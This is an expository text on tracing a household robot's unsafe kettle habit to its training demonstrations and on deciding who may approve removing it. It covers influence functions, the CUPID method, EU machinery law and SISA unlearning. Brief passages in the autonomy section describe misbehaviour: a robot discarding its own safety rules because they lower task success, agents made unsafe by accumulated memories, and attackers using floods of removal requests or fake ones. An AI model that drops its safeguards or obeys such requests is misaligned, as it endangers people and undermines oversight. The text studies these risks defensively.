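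## Tracing unsafe behaviour to what taught it

The robot spills boiling water while carrying the kettle to the table. Several things could have caused the spill, most obviously the demonstrations of fast carrying, and deleting demonstrations would fix only some of them.

### Separating the possible causes

| Possible cause | How it could spill the water | A way to check, using cold water |
|---|---|---|
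| Fault outside the policy | A worn wrist joint sags under the weight | Compare the commanded motion with the recorded motion |
| Perception error | The robot takes the full kettle for an empty one | Repeat in different light and from other angles |
| Changed environment | The owner's new kettle pours at a smaller tilt than the old one | Repeat with the old kettle |
| Bad demonstration | Someone carried a full kettle fast and tilted | Watch the demonstrations |
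| False association | People showed fast trips in the morning with an empty kettle and slow trips in the evening with a full one, so the robot ties speed to daylight | Carry a full kettle at both times of day |

Changing the training data will not help if the wrist joint is worn. Monitoring the robot during operation can provide some evidence of whether the cause is mechanical or learned. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines tracing failures to training data with monitors that check for inconsistent actions or stalled progress. A consistent habit like the kettle carry might trigger neither alarm, so the lack of an alarm would not rule out a learned cause.

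Perception errors are harder to isolate in a vision-language-action model. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps the red cup when told to pick up the blue one. The mistake could come from the part that processes the image, the part that connects image features to words, or a habit of reaching for the red cup whatever the instruction. Swapping the cups' positions, and then changing only the instruction, would help tell these causes apart.

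Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, set up three tasks on real robots that illustrate the remaining causes. In the first, the robot ties a rope in a figure of eight, and some of the 160 demonstrations are clumsy, with uneven progress and repeated attempts. In the second, it tucks a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations slide the bin and 40 lift it into position first. The trained policy only ever slid the bin. The sliding demonstrations were good for the original bin, but the policy failed every time after the testers shifted the weight inside.

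In the third task, the robot takes a book off a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally if it stands alone and vertically if another book lies on top. Sixty demonstrations show a lone book against a white background, 20 show a book with another on top against white, and 40 show the same arrangement against a dark background. Each demonstration was correct, but together they taught the policy a false association between a white background and pulling horizontally. As a result, it often pulled horizontally against a white background even when another book lay on top, and dropped the upper book.

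To test any of these explanations, the developer has to reproduce the spill, and one repeat without a spill proves little. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained policies on 130 demonstrations of placing a cup, 30 of which taught the robot to release it at the wrong point. One policy failed in 18 of 20 trials, 17 times by knocking things over in the same way, but it worked from two of the starting positions. Failures can also be confined to one layout, as in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), where all 14 failures in a cup task came from the same arrangement of objects. The developer should therefore recreate the layout of the incident before varying it.

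### Influence functions

If the checks point to the training data, the next step is to find which demonstrations caused the unsafe behaviour. The direct method is to leave out one demonstration at a time, retrain the policy and compare the results, but this takes as many training runs as there are demonstrations. An influence function estimates the effect of each omission using a single trained model.

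Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in that average. The best weights shift slightly, and so does any quantity $f$ that depends on them. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is the rate of that change:

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

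Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ makes them fit $z$ worse, so the minus sign gives the direction that fits it better. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. $\nabla f$ converts the shift in weights into a change in $f$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated effect of removal is the influence divided by $-n$.

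For example, suppose the robot learns a single number, its carrying speed, and training sets it to 0.4 metres per second, the average of four demonstrations at 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the gradient for the fast demonstration is $0.4 - 1.0 = -0.6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the demonstration's influence on the speed is 0.6. Removing it should therefore change the speed by about $-0.6/4 = -0.15$, to 0.25. Retraining without it gives 0.2.

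The estimate gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size, because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal. The error shrinks when each example is a smaller share of the data. With 39 slow demonstrations and one fast one, the estimate is 0.2005 and the true answer is 0.2.

### Scoring demonstrations with CUPID

Influence functions usually measure how a training example affects prediction error, which requires a correct answer for each test case. A robot on a new trip has no correct answers to compare against, and a policy that imitates people closely on average can still fail. CUPID instead measures how an example affects the expected return $J$, the average outcome over many runs, where a success counts as $+1$ and a failure as $-1$.

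CUPID uses an identity from reinforcement learning to compute the gradient of $J$ without a model of how kettles and water behave. The probability of a run depends on both the policy's choices and how the world responds, but only the choices depend on the weights. The gradient of $J$ is therefore the average, over runs, of the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. Both are available from recorded runs.

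For an action $a'$ that the robot took in situation $s'$, and a moment $(s,a)$ in a demonstration, Agia and colleagues define the action influence as

$$\Psi_a = -\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(s,a;\theta).$$

It is positive if giving that moment more weight in training would make the robot's action more likely. The score of a whole demonstration $\xi$ over $m$ recorded runs $\tau_i$, each $T$ steps long, is

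$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a .$$

CUPID raises a demonstration's score for supporting actions in successful runs and lowers it for supporting actions in failed ones. The developer runs the policy, records the outcomes, scores every demonstration, removes a chosen number of the lowest-scoring ones and trains a new policy on the rest. CUPID does not edit the old policy, which keeps everything it learned.

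CUPID's experiments score task success, which is the wrong measure for the kettle. Take three recorded runs. In run 1 the robot carries an empty kettle to the table. In run 2 it delivers a full kettle but splashes hot water on the way. In run 3 it spills so much that the delivery fails. The returns for task success are $+1, +1, -1$. If any spill of hot water counts as $-1$, they become $+1, -1, -1$. The influence values below are invented and already summed over each run's steps and divided by its length:

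| Demonstration | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Score for task success | Score counting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full kettle, fast and tilted | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Empty kettle, fast and tilted | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Full saucepan, slow | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Full kettle, slow and upright | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The full-kettle, fast demonstration scores $(0.3 + 0.9 - 0.3)/3 = 0.3$ for task success and $(0.3 - 0.9 - 0.3)/3 = -0.3$ when harm counts. Changing one run's return reverses the whole ranking. A developer who dropped the demonstration with the lowest task-success score would delete the only one that shows how to carry a full kettle safely.

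### CUPID's results

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID in simulation on three tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, each with 300 demonstrations of mixed quality. They used 100 runs of each policy to score the demonstrations and 500 runs to test the retrained policies. CUPID matched or beat a method that selects for demonstration quality, even though CUPID kept demonstrations that are rated lower in the benchmark.

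The best-known result comes from a variant, CUPID-QUALITY, that gives equal weight to the usual score and to a second score that penalises demonstrations with erratic influence values. On Transport, a difficult two-armed task, a policy trained on the data it selected outperformed the official policy of the same type, with less than 33 percent of the demonstrations and under 10 percent of the parameters. The benefit depended heavily on the task. About 15 percent of the data was enough for Lift, the easiest task, but on Square removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so a low score doesn't prove that a demonstration does harm.

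On the physical robot, the team used 25 runs to score the demonstrations and 25 more to test each new policy. Filtering raised success on the bookshelf task from 44 to 84 percent. On the bin task, where the original policy always failed, policies trained on curated data succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time. On the rope task, CUPID improved success by an average of 38 percent across two ways of choosing data.

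CUPID-QUALITY did even better on the rope task but poorly on the other two. It rated the more varied lifting demonstrations as low quality, so the bin policy went back to sliding. The plain version seems better for safety investigations, because a dangerous demonstration can be smooth.

Another method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. It couldn't work on the bin task because there were no successful runs to train on. On the bookshelf task, it appeared to link failure to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, rather than to the white background that triggered the wrong movement. A developer who looks only for what the spills have in common could make the same mistake.

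Data filtered with these small policies also improved π0, a much larger vision-language-action model. A developer could therefore use a small policy to trace a problem with less compute, at least when the problem comes from the demonstrations. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the scoring to π0 directly.

### Where the scores can mislead

The formulas assume that training has reached a true minimum of a smooth loss. Large networks rarely meet that condition, and their Hessians are too big to compute. CUPID compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers and approximates the Hessian. For policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise, it also needs a substitute for the log-probability, and it uses a measure based on the size of the network's output. Earlier work had found this measure more accurate than the training loss, and when CUPID tried the training loss, the demonstrations rated most influential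 rarely resembled what the robot had done. A continual learner departs further from the assumptions because it trains on tasks in sequence, and the latest tasks can have more effect than their share of the data suggests.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality over Quantity* that adding up influence over every step of a run also brings in noise and makes scores unstable, because most moments in a run have nothing to do with the demonstrated moment being scored. They instead use the highest influence on any single test step. That seems well suited to a spill, where only a few seconds of a long trip matter.

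Rare harm is a bigger problem. If the robot spills on 1 percent of its trips, there is a 78 percent chance that 25 test runs will contain no spill, and a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will contain none. Without a spill, every run has a return of $+1$, and the ranking only shows which demonstrations support the robot's current behaviour, including its haste. Agia and colleagues found that rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on the two easier simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport, but those counts are enough only if the problem appears in the runs. The developer can start test runs from the conditions of the incident, or replace the yes-or-no outcome with a graded one, such as the greatest tilt while the full kettle is moving fast, so that near misses also count as evidence.

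Even with plenty of evidence, real faults are harder to find than planted ones. In a simulated task, Li and colleagues ranked demonstrations from most to least suspicious, using a simpler score based on training loss. All of the top 60 were bad when the researchers had constructed the bad demonstrations themselves, but only 43 percent were when the bad demonstrations came from less skilled human operators.

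A method can also score only the demonstrations that were kept. If the replay buffer holds 2 percent of past episodes, the highest-ranked one may simply be the most similar episode that remains. A log of training updates can help. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated a robot that several people corrected in turn, and measured each person's true influence by rerunning the whole deployment without them. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replaying the log with one user left out at a time identified the harmful user in 85 to 95 percent of runs.

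The same method ranked users' influence poorly when the six users merely had different preferences. When users took full control to correct the robot, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Counting each user's relevant corrections gave 0.24 and needed no training. A quicker estimate from the stored weight changes, which is closer to an influence function, gave 0.11. Noise in the reference order may partly explain these low correlations, since each true influence came from a single rerun.

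One user's corrections can also carry another user's influence. If a user nudges the robot only 30 percent of the way toward the action they want, the other 70 percent of the recorded action is still the robot's. One resident's gentle corrections may therefore preserve a habit that another resident taught. To make this visible, the log should store the robot's intended action next to each correction, along with who made the correction and when. It should also record the random seed and number of steps for each update. Such a log is a privacy risk because it contains everyone's corrections.

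Finally, CUPID estimates the effect of removing a group of demonstrations by adding up their individual scores. If ten near-identical demonstrations taught the fast carry, removing any one of them changes little, so each may get a small score even though together they are the cause. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for overlap when choosing which simulated demonstrations to add to a robot's training. Across three real-robot tasks, robots trained with its selections succeeded 85.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.3 percent for CUPID's. However, TUCO looks for demonstrations that complement one another, not ones that become dangerous in combination.

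The kettle habit could be such a combination. One person shows the robot how to hurry with an empty kettle, another shows it how to lift a full one, and the policy learns to hurry with a full one. CUPID's bookshelf result suggests that filtering can sometimes break up a bad combination, but it does so by discarding correct demonstrations. A more direct test is to retrain a small policy without the whole suspect group and see whether the spills stop. If every example is harmless by itself, the removal request has to describe the behaviour, since there is no bad demonstration to name.

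### Building the forget, retain and boundary sets

The forget set should therefore start from a description of the harm: moving fast with a tilted container of hot liquid. The developer can find the limits of that description by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the result is still dangerous.

| Case | Still dangerous? | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Full kettle, fast and tilted | Yes | Forget |
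| Full saucepan, fast and tilted | Yes | Forget |
| Empty kettle, fast and tilted | No | Boundary |
| Full kettle, slow and upright | No | Boundary |
| Full kettle, held still and tilted over a cup | No | Boundary |
| Folding laundry, evacuation routine | Unrelated | Retain |

Where possible, the forget and retain sets should contain parts of demonstrations rather than whole ones. In the 30 bad demonstrations that Li and colleagues studied, the harmful stretch made up only 8.6 percent of the frames. A bad kettle demonstration probably includes a good grasp and lift, so only the carrying stretch belongs in the forget set, and the grasp can go into the retain set. For a privacy request, however, the whole recording has to be removed.

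The robot may lose the ability to pick up a kettle if the forget set includes the grasp, but it may still rush about carrying a saucepan if the set contains only the one kettle in the one kitchen.

It is easy to make the retain set too wide by accident. A random sample of the robot's past trips will include many fast kettle trips that ended well, and training on them will preserve the habit. A set that is too narrow, such as one limited to daily chores, leaves the evacuation routine unprotected. Ranjan and Polyzou warn that their method depends on the quality of all three sets. In one of their tests, removing the protection for retained behaviour reduced task success from 78 to 64 percent, while the rate of safety violations fell only from 5 to 4 percent.

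Choosing the boundary set takes the most judgement. If it includes fairly quick trips with a half-full kettle, it protects a milder version of the habit. If it omits pouring, the robot may learn never to tilt a full kettle and so be unable to make tea.

When the original demonstrations are gone, the developer can fill the sets with the robot's own logged runs or with new recordings made with cold water. That is acceptable for an unsafe behaviour, since the aim is to change what the robot does. A complete request for the kettle might then contain:

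- **Behaviour:** carrying any container of hot liquid fast or tilted, whoever gives the instruction.
- **Evidence:** the original spill, the test runs that reproduced it and their starting conditions, and the checks that ruled out the wrist joint and the camera.
- **Suspected sources:** the demonstrations with the worst harm scores, any copies in the replay buffer, and recordings of the robot's own fast trips that later training could reuse.
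- **Examples:** the forget, retain and boundary sets.
- **Open questions:** which demonstrations no longer exist, and whether the robot copied a bad example or combined harmless ones.

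## Choosing a response and deciding who may approve it

The request for the kettle specifies what is dangerous and what the robot must keep, but not how drastic the remedy should be. The manufacturer could stop the robot from carrying hot liquid while anyone else is in the kitchen, or try to remove the habit from the weights permanently. The possible responses differ most in how easily someone can undo a mistake.

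### From restriction to erasure

| Response | For the kettle | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict operation | Carry hot liquid only when nobody is in the kitchen | Lift the restriction |
| Disable the skill | Stop carrying full kettles | Switch the skill back on |
| Return to an earlier version | Load the weights saved before the kettle demonstrations | Reload the newer version, if someone kept it |
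| Replace the knowledge | Train the robot to carry a full kettle slowly and upright | Restore a backup or retrain |
| Erase the knowledge | Remove the demonstrations, all copies and their effect on the weights | Teach the skill again from nothing |

A restriction is enough when the danger depends on conditions that the robot can reliably recognise. A rule that allows a skill only in an empty kitchen gives little protection if the robot can't see a toddler behind the counter. Disabling the skill avoids that problem, and is enough if the household can manage without it and it has its own switch. A habit stored in shared weights has no such switch, so the manufacturer would have to block something broader, such as lifting any kettle that weighs more than a kilogram.

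Returning to an earlier version works best soon after a bad lesson, before the robot has learned much else. It is also a sensible emergency measure when nobody yet knows the cause. For the kettle it would be wasteful, because the robot would also lose the laundry folding it learned afterwards. The manufacturer would also have to clear the kettle demonstrations from the replay buffer.

Replacement suits knowledge that the robot still needs in a different form. The medicine's location is the simplest case. Replacement is probably the best final result for the kettle too, since the owner still wants tea, but someone has to train and test the new behaviour first.

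Erasure is the only adequate response when merely storing the knowledge does harm. If someone wants the robot to forget a medical treatment, disabling the skill doesn't help, because the disabled skill still reveals the treatment. Erasure may also be necessary when an attacker could get around a block, for instance by copying the weights from a stolen robot. In both cases the manufacturer also has to destroy the backups, because if one survives, the manufacturer has in effect only disabled the skill. Destroying the backups makes erasure irreversible.

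### Precedents from driverless cars

Regulators and companies have limited what self-driving vehicles do without erasing what their software has learned. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless taxis on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into construction zones on freeways and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five affected areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

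EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the order bans driverless freeway testing as well as passenger rides, but that Waymo has said it will continue testing with trained specialists. The company therefore needs the cars to keep their freeway skills so that it can find and fix the fault. A robot maker could similarly allow kettle trips only with cold water and a technician present. Potter adds that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026. A restriction limits harm while it lasts, but the problem may return once the company lifts the restriction.

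In an older case, a manufacturer disabled a single behaviour. In October 2020 Tesla gave some cars a "rolling stop" function, which let them pass through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping first. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, met Tesla twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided to disable the function on 53,822 vehicles through a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's own account, states that the company knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, so Tesla was responding to the hazard rather than to known harm.

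Tesla had an advantage over the kettle's manufacturer because its engineers had designed the rolling stop as a separate function. It worked only when seven written conditions held, such as good visibility and no pedestrians nearby. Tesla also committed to keeping the function off in all later releases. That commitment is simple to keep for a designed feature, but a robot that keeps learning could pick up a similar habit again.

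### Comparing the costs

Rough expected costs can show whether a response is worthwhile. All the figures in this example are invented, in arbitrary units per year. If the robot carries a full kettle 200 times a year, each trip has a 0.001 chance of hurting someone, and an injury costs 500, the expected harm is

$$200 \times 0.001 \times 500 = 100.$$

If the inconvenience of disabling the skill costs 40, the manufacturer should disable it.

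Storing the evacuation routine counts as a loss of 0.1. If the chance of needing it in a given year is 0.01 and lacking it then would be a loss of 1,000, deleting it has an expected loss of $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. The routine is worth keeping, even though the robot has never used it and uses the kettle every day.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Disabling the kettle skill is worthwhile if the chance of harm per trip is above $40/(200\times500) = 0.0004$, or one in 2,500. If the robot has made 300 trips without hurting anyone, the true chance could easily be as high as 0.01. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.0004, the manufacturer would need about 7,500 harmless trips, which would take 37 years in one home. A thousand similar robots could make that many trips in two weeks, so the manufacturer can estimate the risk much better than the owner can.

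The table compares four responses at three possible levels of risk. It assumes that keeping people out of the kitchen removes 70 percent of the harm and imposes a burden of 15 in inconvenience, and that a slower way of carrying removes 95 percent and imposes a burden of 20 in training and lost time.

| Response | Chance of harm 0.0001 | Chance of harm 0.001 | Chance of harm 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
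| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Carry only in an empty kitchen | 18 | 45 | 105 |
| Disable the skill | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Replace it with slow carrying | 20.5 | 25 | 35 |

Suppose the developer sees a 60 percent chance that the risk is the lowest of the three and a 40 percent chance that it is the highest. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $0.6\times10 + 0.4\times300 = 126$, so disabling the skill is still better, even though it is probably an overreaction. If the developer could find out the true risk before choosing between these two responses, the expected cost would fall to $0.6\times10 + 0.4\times40 = 22$. This is a good reason to start with a reversible response. The manufacturer can disable the skill today, test it over the next few weeks and switch it back on if the risk turns out to be small. Without further testing, slow carrying has the lowest expected cost, about 26,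 but someone has to train it first.

The evacuation decision is much less sensitive to the probabilities. Keeping the routine is worthwhile unless the chance of needing it is below one in 10,000 a year. Even if the routine had only a 5 percent chance of still working, its expected value would be 0.5, five times the cost of storing it. But a broken routine could do harm, which is another reason for an occasional fire drill.

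Erasing the kettle skill would mean a loss of at least 40, because the household would be without the skill, just as it would be with the block, and the procedure might damage other skills. Erasure is worth considering only if the block is likely to fail.

These sums also combine harms to different people. Disabling the kettle skill inconveniences the owner, but a visitor may be scalded if it stays enabled. The owner therefore shouldn't be the only person who decides how much risk is acceptable.

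### Keeping the warning and removing the habit

The record of the accident can be worth keeping. If the manufacturer removed every trace of the spill along with the robot's habit of hurrying with a full kettle, the robot would have no protection against the next person who showed it how to do the same.

Zhao, Du and An (2026), in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, built a memory of this kind for a wheeled robot that gets its commands from a language model. Each entry records the command, the scene, the harm and the time. The system blocks any new command that closely resembles a stored one. It also combines recurring cases into general rules, such as a rule against pushing fragile objects. In one example, the memory contained a case in which pushing a vase had broken it. When the planner proposed pushing a glass vase, the system blocked the command and prompted the planner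 for another, which was to drive around the vase.

The test covered 50 scenarios, and the memory started with ten recorded violations:

| Version | Safe (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Wrongly blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 52 | 98 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 78 | 89 | 11 |
| Memory of unsafe events | 94 | 97 | 3 |

The memory was safer than the fixed rules and interfered less. Zhao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and 50 scenarios are too few to show how the system would handle rare accidents. The filter is also limited to checking commands. It can stop "push the vase", but "bring the kettle" is a harmless command whose danger depends on how the arm carries it out. A warning about the kettle would have to limit speed and tilt directly.

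*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller record that also covers how other people responded, how the robot recovered and what it had assumed. For the kettle, the record might contain:

- **Situation:** a full kettle of boiling water, with the resident sitting at the table.
- **Action:** a fast trip with the kettle tilted forward.
- **Consequence:** water on the floor and a near miss for the resident.
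- **Recovery:** the robot stopped and the resident moved away.
- **Assumption:** the kettle has an open spout.
- **Source:** the robot's own sensors and the owner's report, with the date.

The robot needs to keep this record out of the replay buffer. If later training uses the recording of the spill as an example of an ordinary kettle trip, the robot will learn the habit from the record meant to warn against it. The paper also recommends making such memories revisable, since a new sensor or changed conditions can make them wrong. If the owner buys a kettle with a locking lid, the warning may no longer apply, and the recorded assumption shows why.

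A warning can conflict with privacy if it includes video of the person who was nearly scalded. The manufacturer can usually delete the video and the name and keep the facts about the kettle. If the accident itself would reveal something private, the manufacturer may have to delete the whole record and rely on a general speed limit for hot liquids.

Dangerous knowledge can be useful for more than warnings. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. Safety systems may therefore need some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove. Knowing how a full kettle spills lets the household robot pour tea and could also help it notice a child about to pull the kettle over. If the robot knows how to unlock the front door, it can save the resident in a fire, but it could also let a burglar in.

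No forget set can separate safe uses of the door from unsafe ones, because the robot makes the same movement in different circumstances. Barez and colleagues suggest controlling access to such knowledge according to context. The robot could unlock the door when the smoke alarm sounds or when it recognises the resident's request, and refuse otherwise. This restricts the knowledge without erasing it, so its safety depends on how hard those conditions are to fake.

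### Should the robot decide alone?

Robots can react much faster than people. After a spill, a robot can stop carrying kettles immediately, while its owner may be asleep and the manufacturer may take days to investigate. Robots also make too many small decisions for people to review. If 10,000 robots each let five memories expire a day, spending a minute checking each one would take more than 800 hours a day.

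Keeping everything by default until a person has time to review it can also be dangerous. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found that harmless memories from earlier tasks can gradually make a language-model agent unsafe on later, unrelated tasks, without any attacker.

Robots that are out of contact have to decide for themselves whether to use a memory. Inspection and rescue robots may reuse an old action because the scene looks familiar, even though the route has changed or the battery is too low. *MemoGuard* (2026) checks the stored action against the map, the battery and earlier outcomes, and switches to fresh reasoning if the check fails. In a simulator, this reduced battery safety violations by 76.6 percent compared with reusing the closest match. It also made 21.4 percent fewer calls to fresh reasoning than a robot that reasoned afresh every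 time. These results support letting a robot decline to use a memory, which is a much smaller step than letting it delete one.

The main argument against full autonomy is that some losses are permanent and nobody notices them in time. If the robot deletes the evacuation routine, people may not discover the mistake until there is a fire.

Attackers could also exploit a robot that obeys every removal request. A visitor might tell it to forget its rule about opening the door to strangers. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends a language model so many removal requests that the model collapses. Even without an attacker, when a standard method was applied to one request after another, the model began rapidly losing what it was supposed to keep after only 25 requests.

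A robot may also discard its own safety rules because they seem to hinder its tasks. A rule against hurrying with hot liquid slows some deliveries and blocks others, so it scores badly on task success unless accidents count as failures. If the robot applied TrackRL's method for judging skills to its safety rules, it could permanently ban the very rules that prevent accidents.

Barez and colleagues conclude that it is hard for fully automated unlearning to balance safety against usefulness, and that automatic detection with human oversight may be necessary even though it is hard to scale. Human oversight can also fail, because the owner may approve every notice without reading it, or may be the person who taught the robot to hurry.

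### A proposed division of authority

What the robot may do alone should depend on how much a mistake could cost before someone notices and reverses it. Autonomy is therefore easiest to justify for stopping a behaviour and hardest for permanent deletion. Under the invented costs, disabling the kettle skill by mistake costs about 0.11 a day, and the owner will notice at breakfast. Deleting the evacuation routine by mistake costs 10 a year and may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

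The robot should also have more freedom to add a safeguard than to remove one. Emergency skills are an exception, because a robot that stops unlocking doors as a precaution could trap someone in a fire. The following proposal applies these principles, but no study has validated it as a whole.

| Who decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The robot alone | Stop after a spill; refuse a memory that fails a safety check; record the medicine's new location and mark the old one as outdated; let ordinary sensor snapshots expire |
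| The robot provisionally, with later review by a person | Disable the kettle skill; return to the last tested version; move an unused skill to an archive |
| A person in advance | Switch a disabled skill back on; loosen a safety rule; delete a warning or an emergency routine; retrain shared weights to remove something; erase anything permanently |

Provisional decisions need a safe default in case nobody reviews them. The disabled kettle skill should stay disabled, and the archived skill should stay archived. The robot should also limit how many skills it disables before it calls for help, because otherwise someone could shut it down completely by staging accidents.

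Who should approve a response depends on the decision. The owner knows where the medicine is and whether the household can do without the kettle skill. The manufacturer should approve changes to shared weights and safety rules, since it can test them and may have data from other homes. If the knowledge concerns a person's private life, that person should be able to request its erasure even if someone else owns the robot. The manufacturer should then confirm who is asking and check whether the law requires it to keep any of the records.

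Anyone in the room should be able to tell the robot to stop, but only an identified person with the right authority should be able to make it forget. The robot should also log each request and decision where its own cleanup routines can't delete them. DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that records of an agent's actions could help people monitor and control it, but warns that such memory brings significant new risks.

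Under this division, a false reading could still make the robot turn off a skill that a disabled resident depends on, and even a day without it might be serious. For such a resident, the manufacturer should agree in advance which skills the robot may never turn off by itself. A trial would also have to measure whether people review the notices properly, since a careless approval can do as much damage as an automatic deletion.

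### Legal duties in the European Union

European law already limits how far a learning machine may change its own rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements affect removal directly:

| Requirement | Consequence for a learning robot |
|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning | The robot may not delete its own speed limit for hot liquids |
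| The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | A newly learned skill may not take it outside those limits |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | The manufacturer needs a working way to correct unsafe learned behaviour |
| A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload | A return to earlier safety software has to leave a record |
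| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year | A cleanup routine may not delete these data early |

The regulation allows both sets of records to be used only to show authorities that the machine complies, so the robot's own warnings should probably be stored separately. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended learning. If machine learning performs a safety function and can change its own behaviour, the product must go through one of the regulation's stricter approval procedures.

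A household robot may fall outside these rules. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it is not obvious whether a mobile robot with arms counts as a household appliance. The same robot would be much harder to exclude if it worked in a hotel.

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of such systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that trains on recordings of its own fast kettle trips seems to have this kind of feedback loop. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change how they behave, which plausibly include fake removal requests. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and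 Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

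Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this change because workers can be injured or killed when AI that protects them fails. However, the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the deadline is the same as for other regulated products. Whether protection weakens will depend mostly on what the Commission writes.

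Until then, the duty to keep a machine correctable at all times is the closest these rules come to requiring unlearning. The manufacturer can choose whether to restrict, disable, replace or erase. But it has to make the robot correctable before selling it, and a control policy that mixes every habit into the same weights leaves few ways to correct just one.

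## Building a learner whose parts can be deleted

A manufacturer that expects to remove knowledge later can train the robot in a way that makes removal easier. If one set of weights holds only what the robot learned from the kettle demonstrations, the manufacturer can delete that set and know what it removed. But separate parts take up more storage and learn less from one another. The manufacturer also has to decide how to divide the knowledge before it knows what will turn out to be unsafe.

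### Splitting the data among several models

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known design of this kind, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). SISA divides the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange updates. Within a shard, the model trains on one slice of the data, then on two slices, and so on, and the system saves the weights before adding each slice. To make a prediction, the system takes a majority vote of the models or averages their outputs.

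To delete an example, the developer loads the weights saved just before training on the example's slice began, then resumes training without the example. The models for the other shards don't change. With 20 shards, a single request requires retraining on at most about 5 percent of the data. The removal is exact because none of the remaining models were trained on the example.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If $K$ requests arrive together and fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on, out of $N$, is

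$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K.$$

With 20 shards and a large dataset, eight deletion requests affect about 34 percent of the data and 60 requests affect about 95 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, deletion was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark, deletion was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The correct label was among the system's five best guesses 19 percentage points less often, because each model had seen too few examples of each class. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduced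 the accuracy loss. With ten shards on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, accuracy on the same measure fell by less than one percentage point.

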